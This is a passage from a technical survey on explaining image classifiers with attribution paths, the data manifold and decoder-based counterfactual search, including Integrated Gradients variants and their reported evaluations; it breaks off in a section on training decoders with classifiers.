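# Using generative decoders to build realistic counterfactual paths for explaining image classifiers

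## Attribution paths, counterfactuals and image decoders: the background

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class it has learned. Explaining one of its answers means finding out what in the image led to that score. For example, *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, to decide whether the person in a photograph is blond. It classified 94 percent of the test photographs correctly. Hair is the obvious reason for it to call a face "blond", but it may also respond to make-up or the background if those often appeared with blond hair in its training data.

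One family of explanation methods starts from a second image, such as the same face with dark hair, changes it into the photograph in small steps, and records how the classifier's score changes at each step. The result depends on the images in between. If every pixel simply fades from one image to the other, these tend to look like double exposures, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A generative decoder, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, can produce in-between images that look like photographs.

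### Scores, gradients and two kinds of explanation

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, so each possible image of that size is one point in a "pixel space" with 12,288 dimensions. Below, "pixel i" means one entry xᵢ of the list, and f(x) is the classifier's score for one chosen class, here "blond". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, uses the logit for f, which is the raw number the network produces before converting its outputs into probabilities. Other authors use the probability. The choice changes the scale of an explanation but not the formulas.

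The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one gives the rate at which the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter and all other pixels stayed the same. One backward pass through the network computes them all, so the gradient is a quick first explanation, but it describes f only very close to x. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a one-pixel function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the score rises by about 0.993, all of it due to the pixel, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Similarly, when a classifier's score for "blond" is already near its maximum, small changes to the hair may barely affect the score, even though the hair produced it.

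Attribution maps and counterfactuals are two ways to explain a classifier's output on an image x. An attribution map gives each pixel a number, positive if the pixel raised the classifier's score and negative if it lowered it. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map over the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines them relative to the classifier's output on a reference image x′, called the baseline. A counterfactual is a realistic version of x, altered as little as possible, that the classifier labels differently.

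A counterfactual can reveal things that a heat map cannot. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a data set of circles and squares in which every circle is twice as large as the squares, so a classifier could learn to separate them by size alone. An attribution map would highlight the object whether the classifier used size or shape, because it can only mark what is in the picture. If the classifier relied on size, the counterfactual of a square would be a larger square, which would reveal that reliance.

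Adversarial examples are similar to counterfactuals but unhelpful as explanations, because they change the classifier's answer without changing the image in a way that is meaningful to a human viewer. Dombrowski and colleagues made both from a CelebA portrait that their classifier had labelled "not blond". For the adversarial example, they repeatedly nudged each pixel in the direction of the gradient until the classifier gave "blond" a probability above 99 percent. The face looked the same as before, and the difference from the original resembled unstructured noise. Their counterfactual reached the same confidence, but it differed from the original in visible features of the face. Both images change the label, so realism is needed to distinguish them, and defining realism precisely takes some geometry.

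### Adding up gradients along a path

A path is a smooth curve of images γ(t), where t runs from 0 to 1. It starts at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the image to be explained, γ(1) = x. Path attribution gives pixel i the amount

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

The formula divides the path into many small steps, multiplies the gradient for pixel i at each step by the change in that pixel, and adds up the products. A pixel receives credit only at steps where it is changing and the score is sensitive to it. In the one-pixel example above, the sum includes the steep part of the curve near 0, so it comes to the full 0.993.

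The attributions also balance. The sum over all pixels equals the difference in score between the two ends of the path, a property that the literature calls completeness. It follows from the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus:

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt),

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ d/dt f(γ(t)) dt = f(x) − f(x′).

This argument does not depend on the shape of the path, so completeness holds for every path with these endpoints, provided f is differentiable along it except at isolated kinks. Completeness therefore cannot be used to choose between these paths.

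How the total is divided among the pixels does depend on the path. Suppose an image has two pixels and f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and let both pixels go from 0 to 1. If they rise together along a straight line, each receives ½. If x₁ rises first and x₂ follows, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1, because the product stays at 0 while x₁ changes. The division also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that starting the same function at (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ no longer changes. All these attributions are correct, but they describe different comparisons.

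Existing theorems suggest that a better formula would not remove the ambiguity. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of a path from the sharing of credit along it. They prove that, for a given path, the integral above is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. These include completeness, linearity in f, and invariance to the speed of travel along the path. The credit of pixel i must also depend on f only through that pixel's own products of gradient and change. The proof relies heavily on this last condition, so someone who rejects it need not accept the conclusion. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier borrowed a related uniqueness result from the economics of cost sharing. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, are more cautious about borrowing such results,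 on the ground that neural networks behave differently from the cost functions economists had in mind. Still, researchers in this area argue about the path and its starting point, and hardly any dispute the integral itself.

The starting point of an attribution path is meant to represent the absence of whatever is being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image with a score close to zero, such as a black one, and their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from there to the input image. But Akhtar and Jalwana note that "absence" has no clear definition for images, since a black pixel may represent missing information or part of a black cat. Starting from a counterfactual can avoid this problem. If the input is a blond face and the starting point x′ is the same face with dark hair, the missing feature is blondness, and the attributions divide up the difference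 in score, f(blond face) − f(dark-haired face). This combines the two kinds of explanation, since the counterfactual is one end of the path and the attribution map is computed along it.

### The data manifold

Almost every point in pixel space looks like static, so picking the 12,288 numbers of a small image at random would almost never produce a face. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that realistic images lie on or near a curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along this surface changes an image in the ways a real photograph can vary, such as when a head turns or the light changes. The tangent space at an image is the set of directions in which one can move and, to first order, stay on the surface.

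An image need not lie exactly on the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues give the surface a small thickness in their mathematics, which they attribute to noise in the data. The surface also need not be flat. A point halfway along the straight line between two faces is usually a blend of both rather than a third face. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to distance along the surface. Rotating a handwritten digit slightly can change many pixels, though a viewer would call the change tiny. The hypothesis does not specify how many dimensions the surface has or whether it comes in one piece, and it provides no test for whether a given image belongs to it. For that, researchers train a generative model, so "on-manifold" in practice means plausible under that model.

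The manifold picture can explain why following the gradient in pixel space tends to produce noise. Training images constrain the classifier's behaviour on the manifold but leave it largely open elsewhere. Most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold, and Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the gradient very probably points in such a direction. A short step along it then changes the label without changing the image's content. They also found that adversarial examples were no farther from the training images than the originals or the counterfactuals in pixel space, but were farther in the coordinates of a generative model. This is consistent with adversarial examples lying off the manifold, though the evidence concerns the manifold as one trained model represents it.

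### Four kinds of generative model

A decoder D turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image D(z). The space of all codes is the latent space. The set of all images D can produce is its range, which only approximates the data manifold. Three properties of a generative model matter for building paths: whether it comes with an encoder E that finds the code of an existing image, whether the map between codes and images is invertible, and whether the latent space has fewer dimensions than pixel space.

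An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a short code, and a decoder D, which reconstructs the image from that code. The two are trained together to minimise the squared difference between x and D(E(x)). Dombrowski and colleagues note that E and D are true inverses of each other only on the data manifold, and only if training is perfect and the latent space has exactly as many dimensions as the manifold. Otherwise, encoding and decoding an image loses information.

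A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the same two parts, but its encoder returns a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate instead of a single value. An extra term in the training loss keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. This helps when moving between codes, because a plain autoencoder may leave gaps in the latent space where its decoder never learned to produce sensible output.

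A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder, called the generator, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Because a GAN has no encoder, explaining the classifier's answer on a real photograph first requires a search for a code that reproduces the photograph, a step known as GAN inversion. The usual approach adjusts z until D(z) resembles x, either pixel by pixel or in the internal activations of an auxiliary network. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that this search can stop at a poor solution, and that even an ideally trained GAN may lack a unique code for a given photograph.

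A normalizing flow is a chain of exactly invertible layers. It needs no separate encoder, because inverting the decoder recovers an image's code without loss. Every layer must have as many dimensions as the image, so flows use a lot of memory at high resolution. A flow also has a code for every point in pixel space, including static, so an image can lie in the flow's range without being realistic. The relevant measure of realism is how much probability the flow assigns to the image's neighbourhood.

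| Model | From image to code | Invertible? | Latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | encoder | approximately, near the data | usually smaller than pixel space |
| VAE | encoder, giving a mean and a spread | approximately, near the data | usually smaller than pixel space |
| GAN | no encoder; needs an inversion step | not in general | usually smaller than pixel space |
| Normalizing flow | exact inverse of the decoder | yes, everywhere | same size as pixel space |

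A decoder D turns a curve z(t) in the latent space into a path of images γ(t) = D(z(t)). The attribution formula is unchanged, and the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of pixels with respect to latent coordinates, determines how fast each pixel changes. Completeness still holds, but a path that runs to the code of x ends at the decoded copy D(E(x)) rather than at x. The attributions therefore sum to f(D(E(x))) − f(γ(0)) and explain the classifier's output for the copy. The reconstruction gap is the difference between x and its copy, together with the resulting difference in f. A flow has no gap beyond rounding error, but for the other models the gap can be large enough to change the label.

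### How researchers score maps and images

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two common tests of attribution maps, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, most important first, and plots the class probability as it falls. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better map. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an almost empty image, so a larger area is better. Both tests must fill in missing pixels, and the choice of fill can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch on a plain canvas may pass for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, but fill deleted pixels with a constant, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained.

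Images with holes are off-manifold, so a falling score may reflect their strange look rather than the loss of important pixels. This affects both insertion and deletion, so one can subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. *Poly-CAM* (2022) proposed the plain difference, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called DiffID. At each fraction δ, DiffID takes the score of an image that keeps only the top 1 − δ of the pixels and subtracts the score of an image that has lost the top δ. (The printed definition has deletion remove the least important pixels, which would leave the same pixels in both images and must be a slip.) Their results on the network ResNet-34 show why one test is not enough. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient scored almost the same on insertion, at 0.489 and 0.487. On deletion, where lower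 is better, the plain gradient scored 0.175 and Integrated Gradients 0.425, which is worse than the 0.356 of a random ordering. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction reduces the effect of unfamiliar images but does not remove it.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images look, for instance a photograph and its decoded copy. Pixel distance measures this poorly because some changes, such as blurring, alter an image's appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgments of similarity and found that the internal activations of image networks matched them far better than the classic measures did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes computing LPIPS by feeding both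 images through such a network, weighting the activations at several layers, taking the differences, averaging them over the image and summing over the layers. A low value means the two images look alike to people, but the classifier f is a different network and may still respond to them differently.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, typically real and generated ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. It passes both sets through a network called Inception, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of resulting features, and computes from the means μ and covariances Σ

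FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

FID remains a standard measure of generative models, with lower scores being better. However, it evaluates sets of images and can move in the opposite direction from the quality of single images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) increased the number of steps that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 used per picture. Scores from a model that rates individual pictures improved, while FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, got worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from a drift towards simpler compositions with a single subject. A batch of counterfactuals can therefore have a low FID even if some of them look wrong.

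## Straight paths through pixel space and their faults (from 2017)

Most work on attribution paths starts from Integrated Gradients (IG), the straight-line method of Sundararajan and colleagues. Its path from the baseline x′ to the input x is

γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′).

Every pixel changes at a constant rate along this line, so dγᵢ/dt is just xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the general formula for path attribution becomes

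IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

A pixel's attribution is therefore its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line. Software approximates this average by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points and taking the mean. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 percent of the exact value, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

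The in-between images are dimmed copies of the photograph when the baseline is black. At t = 0.3, every pixel has 30 percent of its final brightness. If the baseline is another photograph, the in-between images are blends of the two, like double exposures.

### The case for a straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms because they did not trust experiments to evaluate attribution methods. When a test gives an odd result, they argued, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the attribution method, the classifier or the altered test images.

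The sensitivity axiom says that if an input and a baseline differ in a single pixel but get different scores, that pixel must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this whenever the score has levelled off at the input. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. Some older methods violate it, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use special rules to pass credit backwards through the network's layers. Every path method satisfies both axioms, so a further condition is needed to single out the straight line.

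That condition, symmetry, requires two pixels to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in both the baseline and the input. On any path from a black image to a white one other than the straight path, some pixel is brighter than another at some point. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a symmetric function whose value changes only during that stretch, so the two pixels receive unequal attributions.

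This argument is weaker than it looks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites other researchers' counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers four replacement sets of axioms. The symmetry condition also has to hold for every possible function. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) notes that other paths can satisfy it too for one particular classifier. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) adds that symmetry ignores where the two pixels are in the picture, which makes it a strange principle for images. None of these axioms requires the in-between images to look like anything the classifier was trained on.

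### Saturation, noise and the choice of baseline

The score often rises early on the path and then hardly changes. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, its rate of change was close to zero from t = 0.3 onwards, so the score had nearly reached its final value when the photograph was still at 30 percent brightness. The remaining 70 percent of the path should have added almost nothing to the attributions, but the gradients stayed large throughout.

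These two facts are compatible because the score's rate of change is the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times pixel change. When the gradient is almost perpendicular to the path, large positive and negative products cancel in the sum but build up as noise in individual pixels, so checking completeness does not reveal the problem. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of the line tend to be correlated, so the noise tends not to average out over many steps.

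The baseline causes another problem. IG multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel with the same value in both images gets an attribution of zero. Akhtar and Jalwana point out that a black baseline therefore hides every black part of the input, however much the classifier depends on it. Xu and colleagues show the baseline's effect on a photograph of a baboon. The map emphasises the light parts of the picture when the baseline is black, but emphasises the animal's pink face and bottom when the baseline is a greyscale copy of the photograph, because only colour then changes along the path.

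A baseline of random noise avoids most exact matches, but the in-between images then contain patterns that are not in the input. Xu and colleagues blame these patterns for false highlights around a starfish. Choosing a baseline with a score near zero is not enough either. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an adversarial example can have such a score, and that its hidden perturbation would then leave traces in the map.

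### Averaging, blurring and guided paths

The simplest fix is to compute IG from several baselines and average the results. Using both a black and a white baseline means every pixel can receive credit, because no pixel matches both. Expected Gradients, which Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) describe in *FRInGe*, draws its baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data themselves. This makes the result less dependent on any single baseline, but the path is no more realistic, because the images along it are blends of unrelated photographs.

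Blur IG, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses a path that starts from an extremely blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. The image at blur level s is the input convolved with a Gaussian of variance proportional to s, and the attribution formula is otherwise unchanged. The choice of a Gaussian comes from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of detail. Among smoothing filters that treat all directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian guarantees that more blurring never strengthens a local peak or dip in brightness, so blurring removes features without creating new ones. The user no longer has to supply a baseline, although the blurred starting image still acts as one.

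Xu and colleagues tested whether the blur path is more natural than the IG path by looking at the last wrong label the classifier gave before settling on the correct one. For a lemon, the most frequent such label was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path. For a junco, a small bird, it was "stingray" on the IG path. They also measured how far the wrong label was from the correct one in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline, a modest improvement.

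Another of their examples gives more direct evidence about the classifier. It correctly classified a container as "eggnog", and only Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG and another common method highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the classifier identified similar containers without packaging labels as "water jug". This suggests that Blur IG highlighted the feature the classifier used in this case.

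Guided IG, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, lets the classifier determine the path. It starts at the baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input.

The aim is to change each pixel while the score is insensitive to it, so that irrelevant pixels collect little noise. But the steps have to run one after another, whereas IG can compute all its gradients in parallel.

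A small example shows how the rule redistributes credit. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 + x₂), and let both pixels go from 0 to 1, so the score rises from 0 to 2. The straight line credits x₁ with 1.5 and x₂ with 0.5. At the starting point the gradients are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The score stays at 0 while x₂ moves, so x₁ receives the full 2. The map is cleaner, but x₂ gets no credit even though the final score would be only 1 without it.

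Kapishnikov and colleagues tested for noise with loops that lead from an image through two random points and back. Every pixel returns to its starting value, and its attribution averages zero over all possible loops. They measured how far each method's attributions were from zero on 10,000 loops. The mean squared error of IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG, depending on the network.

They also compared the methods against human annotations. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well an attribution map picks out the pixels that annotators marked (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The retina images come from a test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

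| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images (ResNet) | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| IG, average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| IG, average of two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

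Guided IG did best on everyday photographs but failed on the retina images. In its intermediate images, some pixels are finished while others are still black, and these images can be far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore added "anchors", points on the line through which the path must pass. With 20 anchors, Guided IG beat every other method in the table on the retina images, but did slightly worse on the other two sets than it had without them. They note that staying near the line makes the path less likely to cross regions unlike the training data. But the line consists of dimmed photographs, and later work (discussed below with the latent-space methods) proved that Guided IG drifts off the data manifold.

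The table does not show which maps best describe the classifier. An edge detector, which ignores the classifier, beat IG on Open Images. Annotators mark objects, but a classifier may also use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

### Pixel-space paths up to 2026

Spectral IG, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, adds coarse structure before fine detail. It treats the difference x − x′ in each colour channel as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

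x − x′ = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each pattern combines one vertical profile uₖ with one horizontal profile vₖ, and σₖ gives its strength. The path fades in the stronger patterns first. Pattern k starts to appear at t = (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁) and reaches full strength ω later. Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. At ω = 1, all patterns fade in together and the method is the same as IG.

On ImageNet with the network ResNet-18, Spectral IG had a DiffID score of 0.342, against 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.159 for IG. It also came first with the two other networks that Kim and colleagues tried, and it took only about 16 percent longer than IG. On a set of pet photographs with ResNet-18, however, Blur IG scored 0.546 and Spectral IG 0.521. For any given number of patterns, the strongest ones from the singular value decomposition give the closest approximation to x − x′ in squared pixel error. Kim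 and colleagues acknowledge that this property justifies the order of the patterns but does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

Geodesic IG, which Salek and Enguehard proposed in 2025, replaces the straight line with the shortest path, measuring length using the classifier's derivatives. Steps through regions where the classifier's output changes sharply count as longer, so the path tends to go around them. The exact path is hard to compute, so the method either searches a graph of neighbouring points or uses a sampling procedure. In tests by Martino and Tschiatschek on ResNet-18, its deletion score was 0.135, compared with 0.178 for IG (lower is better).

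Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, FRInGe, uses no baseline image. They define "no information" as a prediction that gives all C classes the same probability, 1/C, and look for a path of images along which the classifier's prediction gradually becomes uniform. To plan this path, they take the square root of each predicted probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the square roots form a point on a sphere of radius 1, where the shortest route to the uniform prediction is an arc of a great circle. They mark waypoints along this arc and change the input step by step so that its prediction follows them.

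Many changes to an image could produce the same change in the prediction, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint. The basic update subtracts a multiple of the vector v that solves

(G + λI)v = g, where G = J_fᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_f.

Here p is the current prediction and J_f is the matrix of derivatives of the classifier's logits with respect to the pixels. The matrix G measures how much a small change in the image alters the prediction, and λ discourages large pixel changes. FRInGe then adds up gradients along the images it has produced, in reverse order so that the path ends at the input. The attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the last image produced, whose prediction may not be exactly uniform.

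Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks. FRInGe had the best average result on five of them in a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the size of the attributions matches the change in confidence. On ResNet-18 its average was 0.597, compared with 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for IG. On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, Blur IG did best among the ten other methods and also scored better than FRInGe on the two networks that they report in most detail. They suggest that Blur IG may have had an advantage because the tests also removed information by blurring.

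FRInGe also shows how hard it is to keep images realistic without a model of the data. Changing an image until a classifier becomes unsure is close to an adversarial attack. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore add terms that penalise rough changes. Without these terms, the images along the path filled with speckle and most scores were worse. But smoothness is only a crude substitute for realism, because a smooth image may not look like a photograph.

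### Evidence that the data manifold matters

A gradient can be noisy even at the original photograph, before any path is involved, but all these repairs are based on the assumption that noisy attributions come from bad paths. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed that an attribution is more structured and explanatory the closer it lies to the tangent space of the data manifold. To test this, they used a decoder to make a data set of images whose tangent spaces were known.

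They trained a variational autoencoder with ten latent coordinates on handwritten digits. They then drew random latent codes, decoded them into images of 32 by 32 pixels, and labelled the results with an auxiliary classifier. Every image in the new data set lies in the decoder's range, a surface of at most ten dimensions in a space of 1,024. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian J span the tangent space at each image, so the researchers could compute it exactly. They trained a new classifier on these images, which reached over 99 percent test accuracy, and measured for each attribution map A

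r = ‖PA‖ / ‖A‖,

where P projects onto the tangent space. If r = 1 the map lies entirely in the tangent space, and if r = 0 it is perpendicular to it. A random map would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

The plain gradient had an average r of 0.31. This is well above chance, but it means that only about a tenth (0.31²) of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. Multiplying the gradient by the input image raised r to 0.40. On all six data sets in the study, IG and the two other methods tested were better aligned than the plain gradient. For some of these data sets, including the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues had to estimate the tangent space with an autoencoder, so those results are less certain.

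Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare maps without telling them what the maps were. Participants judged the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the perpendicular part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the perpendicular part. When they compared two complete attributions of the same digit, they preferred the better-aligned one by 315 to 143. This supports the claim about structure, but participants could not judge whether a map described the classifier correctly. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the classifier. They conclude that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

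A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have better-aligned gradients. During training, alignment rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier with zero test error can have gradients inside the tangent space for almost half of all images and perpendicular to it for almost all the rest. The proof is for an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network, but a simulation with an ordinary two-layer network showed the same pattern.

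A two-pixel example shows why accuracy leaves so much open. Suppose that in every realistic image the two pixels are equal, and compare two classifiers:

f(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) and g(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 50(x₁ − x₂).

The classifiers f and g agree on every realistic image, because the extra term is zero there. If both pixels rise together from 0 to 1, the path stays on the manifold, but the attributions are ½ and ½ for f and 50.5 and −49.5 for g. A realistic path is therefore not enough to prevent noisy attributions. One would also have to project the gradient onto the manifold's tangent space, which gives ½ and ½ for both classifiers.

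Another option is to change the classifier. Bordt and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. This raised the gradient's r from 0.31 to 0.68 on the generated digits and improved alignment on every other data set they tested.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the tangent space affects its output much less than noise in general. For very small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u. If u is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². For the perpendicular part of the noise it is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². Dividing one by the other gives

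‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖² = 1 − r²,

where r is now the measure of Bordt and colleagues applied to the gradient. Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients are thus the same property when the noise is small. For larger noise the equivalence also depends on how curved the manifold is.

Srinivas and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of several kinds of robust training. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the estimated manifold than to noise along it. As the amount increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still more, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers judged the networks' gradients by comparing them with the changes that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, would make to an image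 to make it more probable. The two were most similar at intermediate levels of robustness.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the relevant surface is smaller than the data manifold, because a realistic image also contains things unrelated to its label. In one experiment they added a letter "A" to every handwritten digit as a distraction. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. Realistic changes to the letter and to the digit both lie in the tangent space of the whole data manifold, so lying in that space would not distinguish them. The researchers do not have a rigorous explanation for why robust training produces this behaviour.

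These findings are of limited help in explaining an existing classifier. Robust training produces a different classifier, whose explanation may reveal little about the original. Projecting the original's gradient onto the tangent space gives a tidier map but discards the classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, which is real and can matter when someone attacks the system. Neither study compared straight paths with decoded ones, so their evidence concerns the direction of the attributions and doesn't show how much a more realistic path would improve them.

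## Searching for a counterfactual through a decoder (from 2018)

A decoder makes it possible to search for a realistic counterfactual without retraining the classifier. The search adjusts the image's latent code instead of its pixels, so every image it tries is one the decoder can produce. It has four steps:

1. Encode the image to get a starting code, z₀ = E(x).
2. Decode the current code and compute the gradient of f(D(z)) with respect to z, working backwards through the classifier and then the decoder.
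3. Move the code a small step along this gradient: zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + λ∇_z f(D(zₖ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score passes a chosen threshold.

Here f is the score for the class that the counterfactual should have, such as "blond" for a dark-haired face. λ sets the step size, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The decoded images D(z₀), D(z₁), D(z₂), … lead from a copy of the photograph to the counterfactual. The reversed sequence is an attribution path with the counterfactual as its baseline. Latent Shift, a method for chest X-rays discussed below, computes the gradient only once and follows it in a straight line.

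### From a pixel search to a latent search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2018 to find counterfactuals by solving an optimisation problem. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, write it in a general form. With x* for the counterfactual and y* for the desired output, it is

x* = argmin over x̃ of L(f(x̃), y*) + c · R(x̃, x).

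The term L measures how far the classifier's output is from y*, R measures how much the input has changed, and the weight c balances the two. Wachter and colleagues used a weighted sum of absolute changes for R. This works well for tabular data such as loan applications, where a small change to a few entries makes a sensible explanation. For images it tends to produce adversarial examples, because a faint pattern of noise can make both terms small.

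The latent form of the problem searches over codes instead:

z* = argmin over z of L(f(D(z)), y*) + c · R(D(z), x), with x* = D(z*).

Joshi and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as xGEMs, short for manifold-guided exemplars, and used it to look for biases in classifiers. Their 2019 method, REVISE, applied it to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision from an automated system. Dombrowski and colleagues note that REVISE focused mainly on tabular data. Its few image examples came from a variational autoencoder, were of fairly low quality, and were not evaluated quantitatively.

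Researchers disagree about whether the penalty R is needed. Without it (c = 0), the problem reduces to the four-step search above. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the two versions on CelebA, using the same decoder and classifier for both. A larger penalty kept the counterfactual closer to the original, especially in pixels. But the search took longer, and a second, independently trained classifier was less likely to agree with the new label, probably because a penalty on pixel changes favours small, noise-like changes, which the latent search was meant to avoid. Goldwasser and Hooker add that such a penalty discourages legitimate changes, such as different lighting, and that there is no good rule for choosing c.

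The argument for the penalty is that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, and the four-step search does not minimize that distance. The search starts at the original and stops at the threshold, so it usually ends up nearby, but a shorter route may exist. With a high threshold, it also continues well past the point where the label changes. Dombrowski and colleagues mostly used 99 percent because it makes the differences easier to see.

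They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues that tries random codes around z₀ instead of following a gradient. It took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded for 438 of 500 images. This shows how much computation the gradient saves, although the comparison put the method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for a GAN and the decoder in the test had a much larger latent space.

### Training the decoder together with the classifier

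A decoder trained only to produce realistic images may not reproduce the details a classifier relies on. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case with a classifier for diabetic macular edema, a disease of the retina. A GAN trained on retinal photographs without using the classifier produced only healthy retinas, so searching its outputs could not have shown what the classifier relies on.

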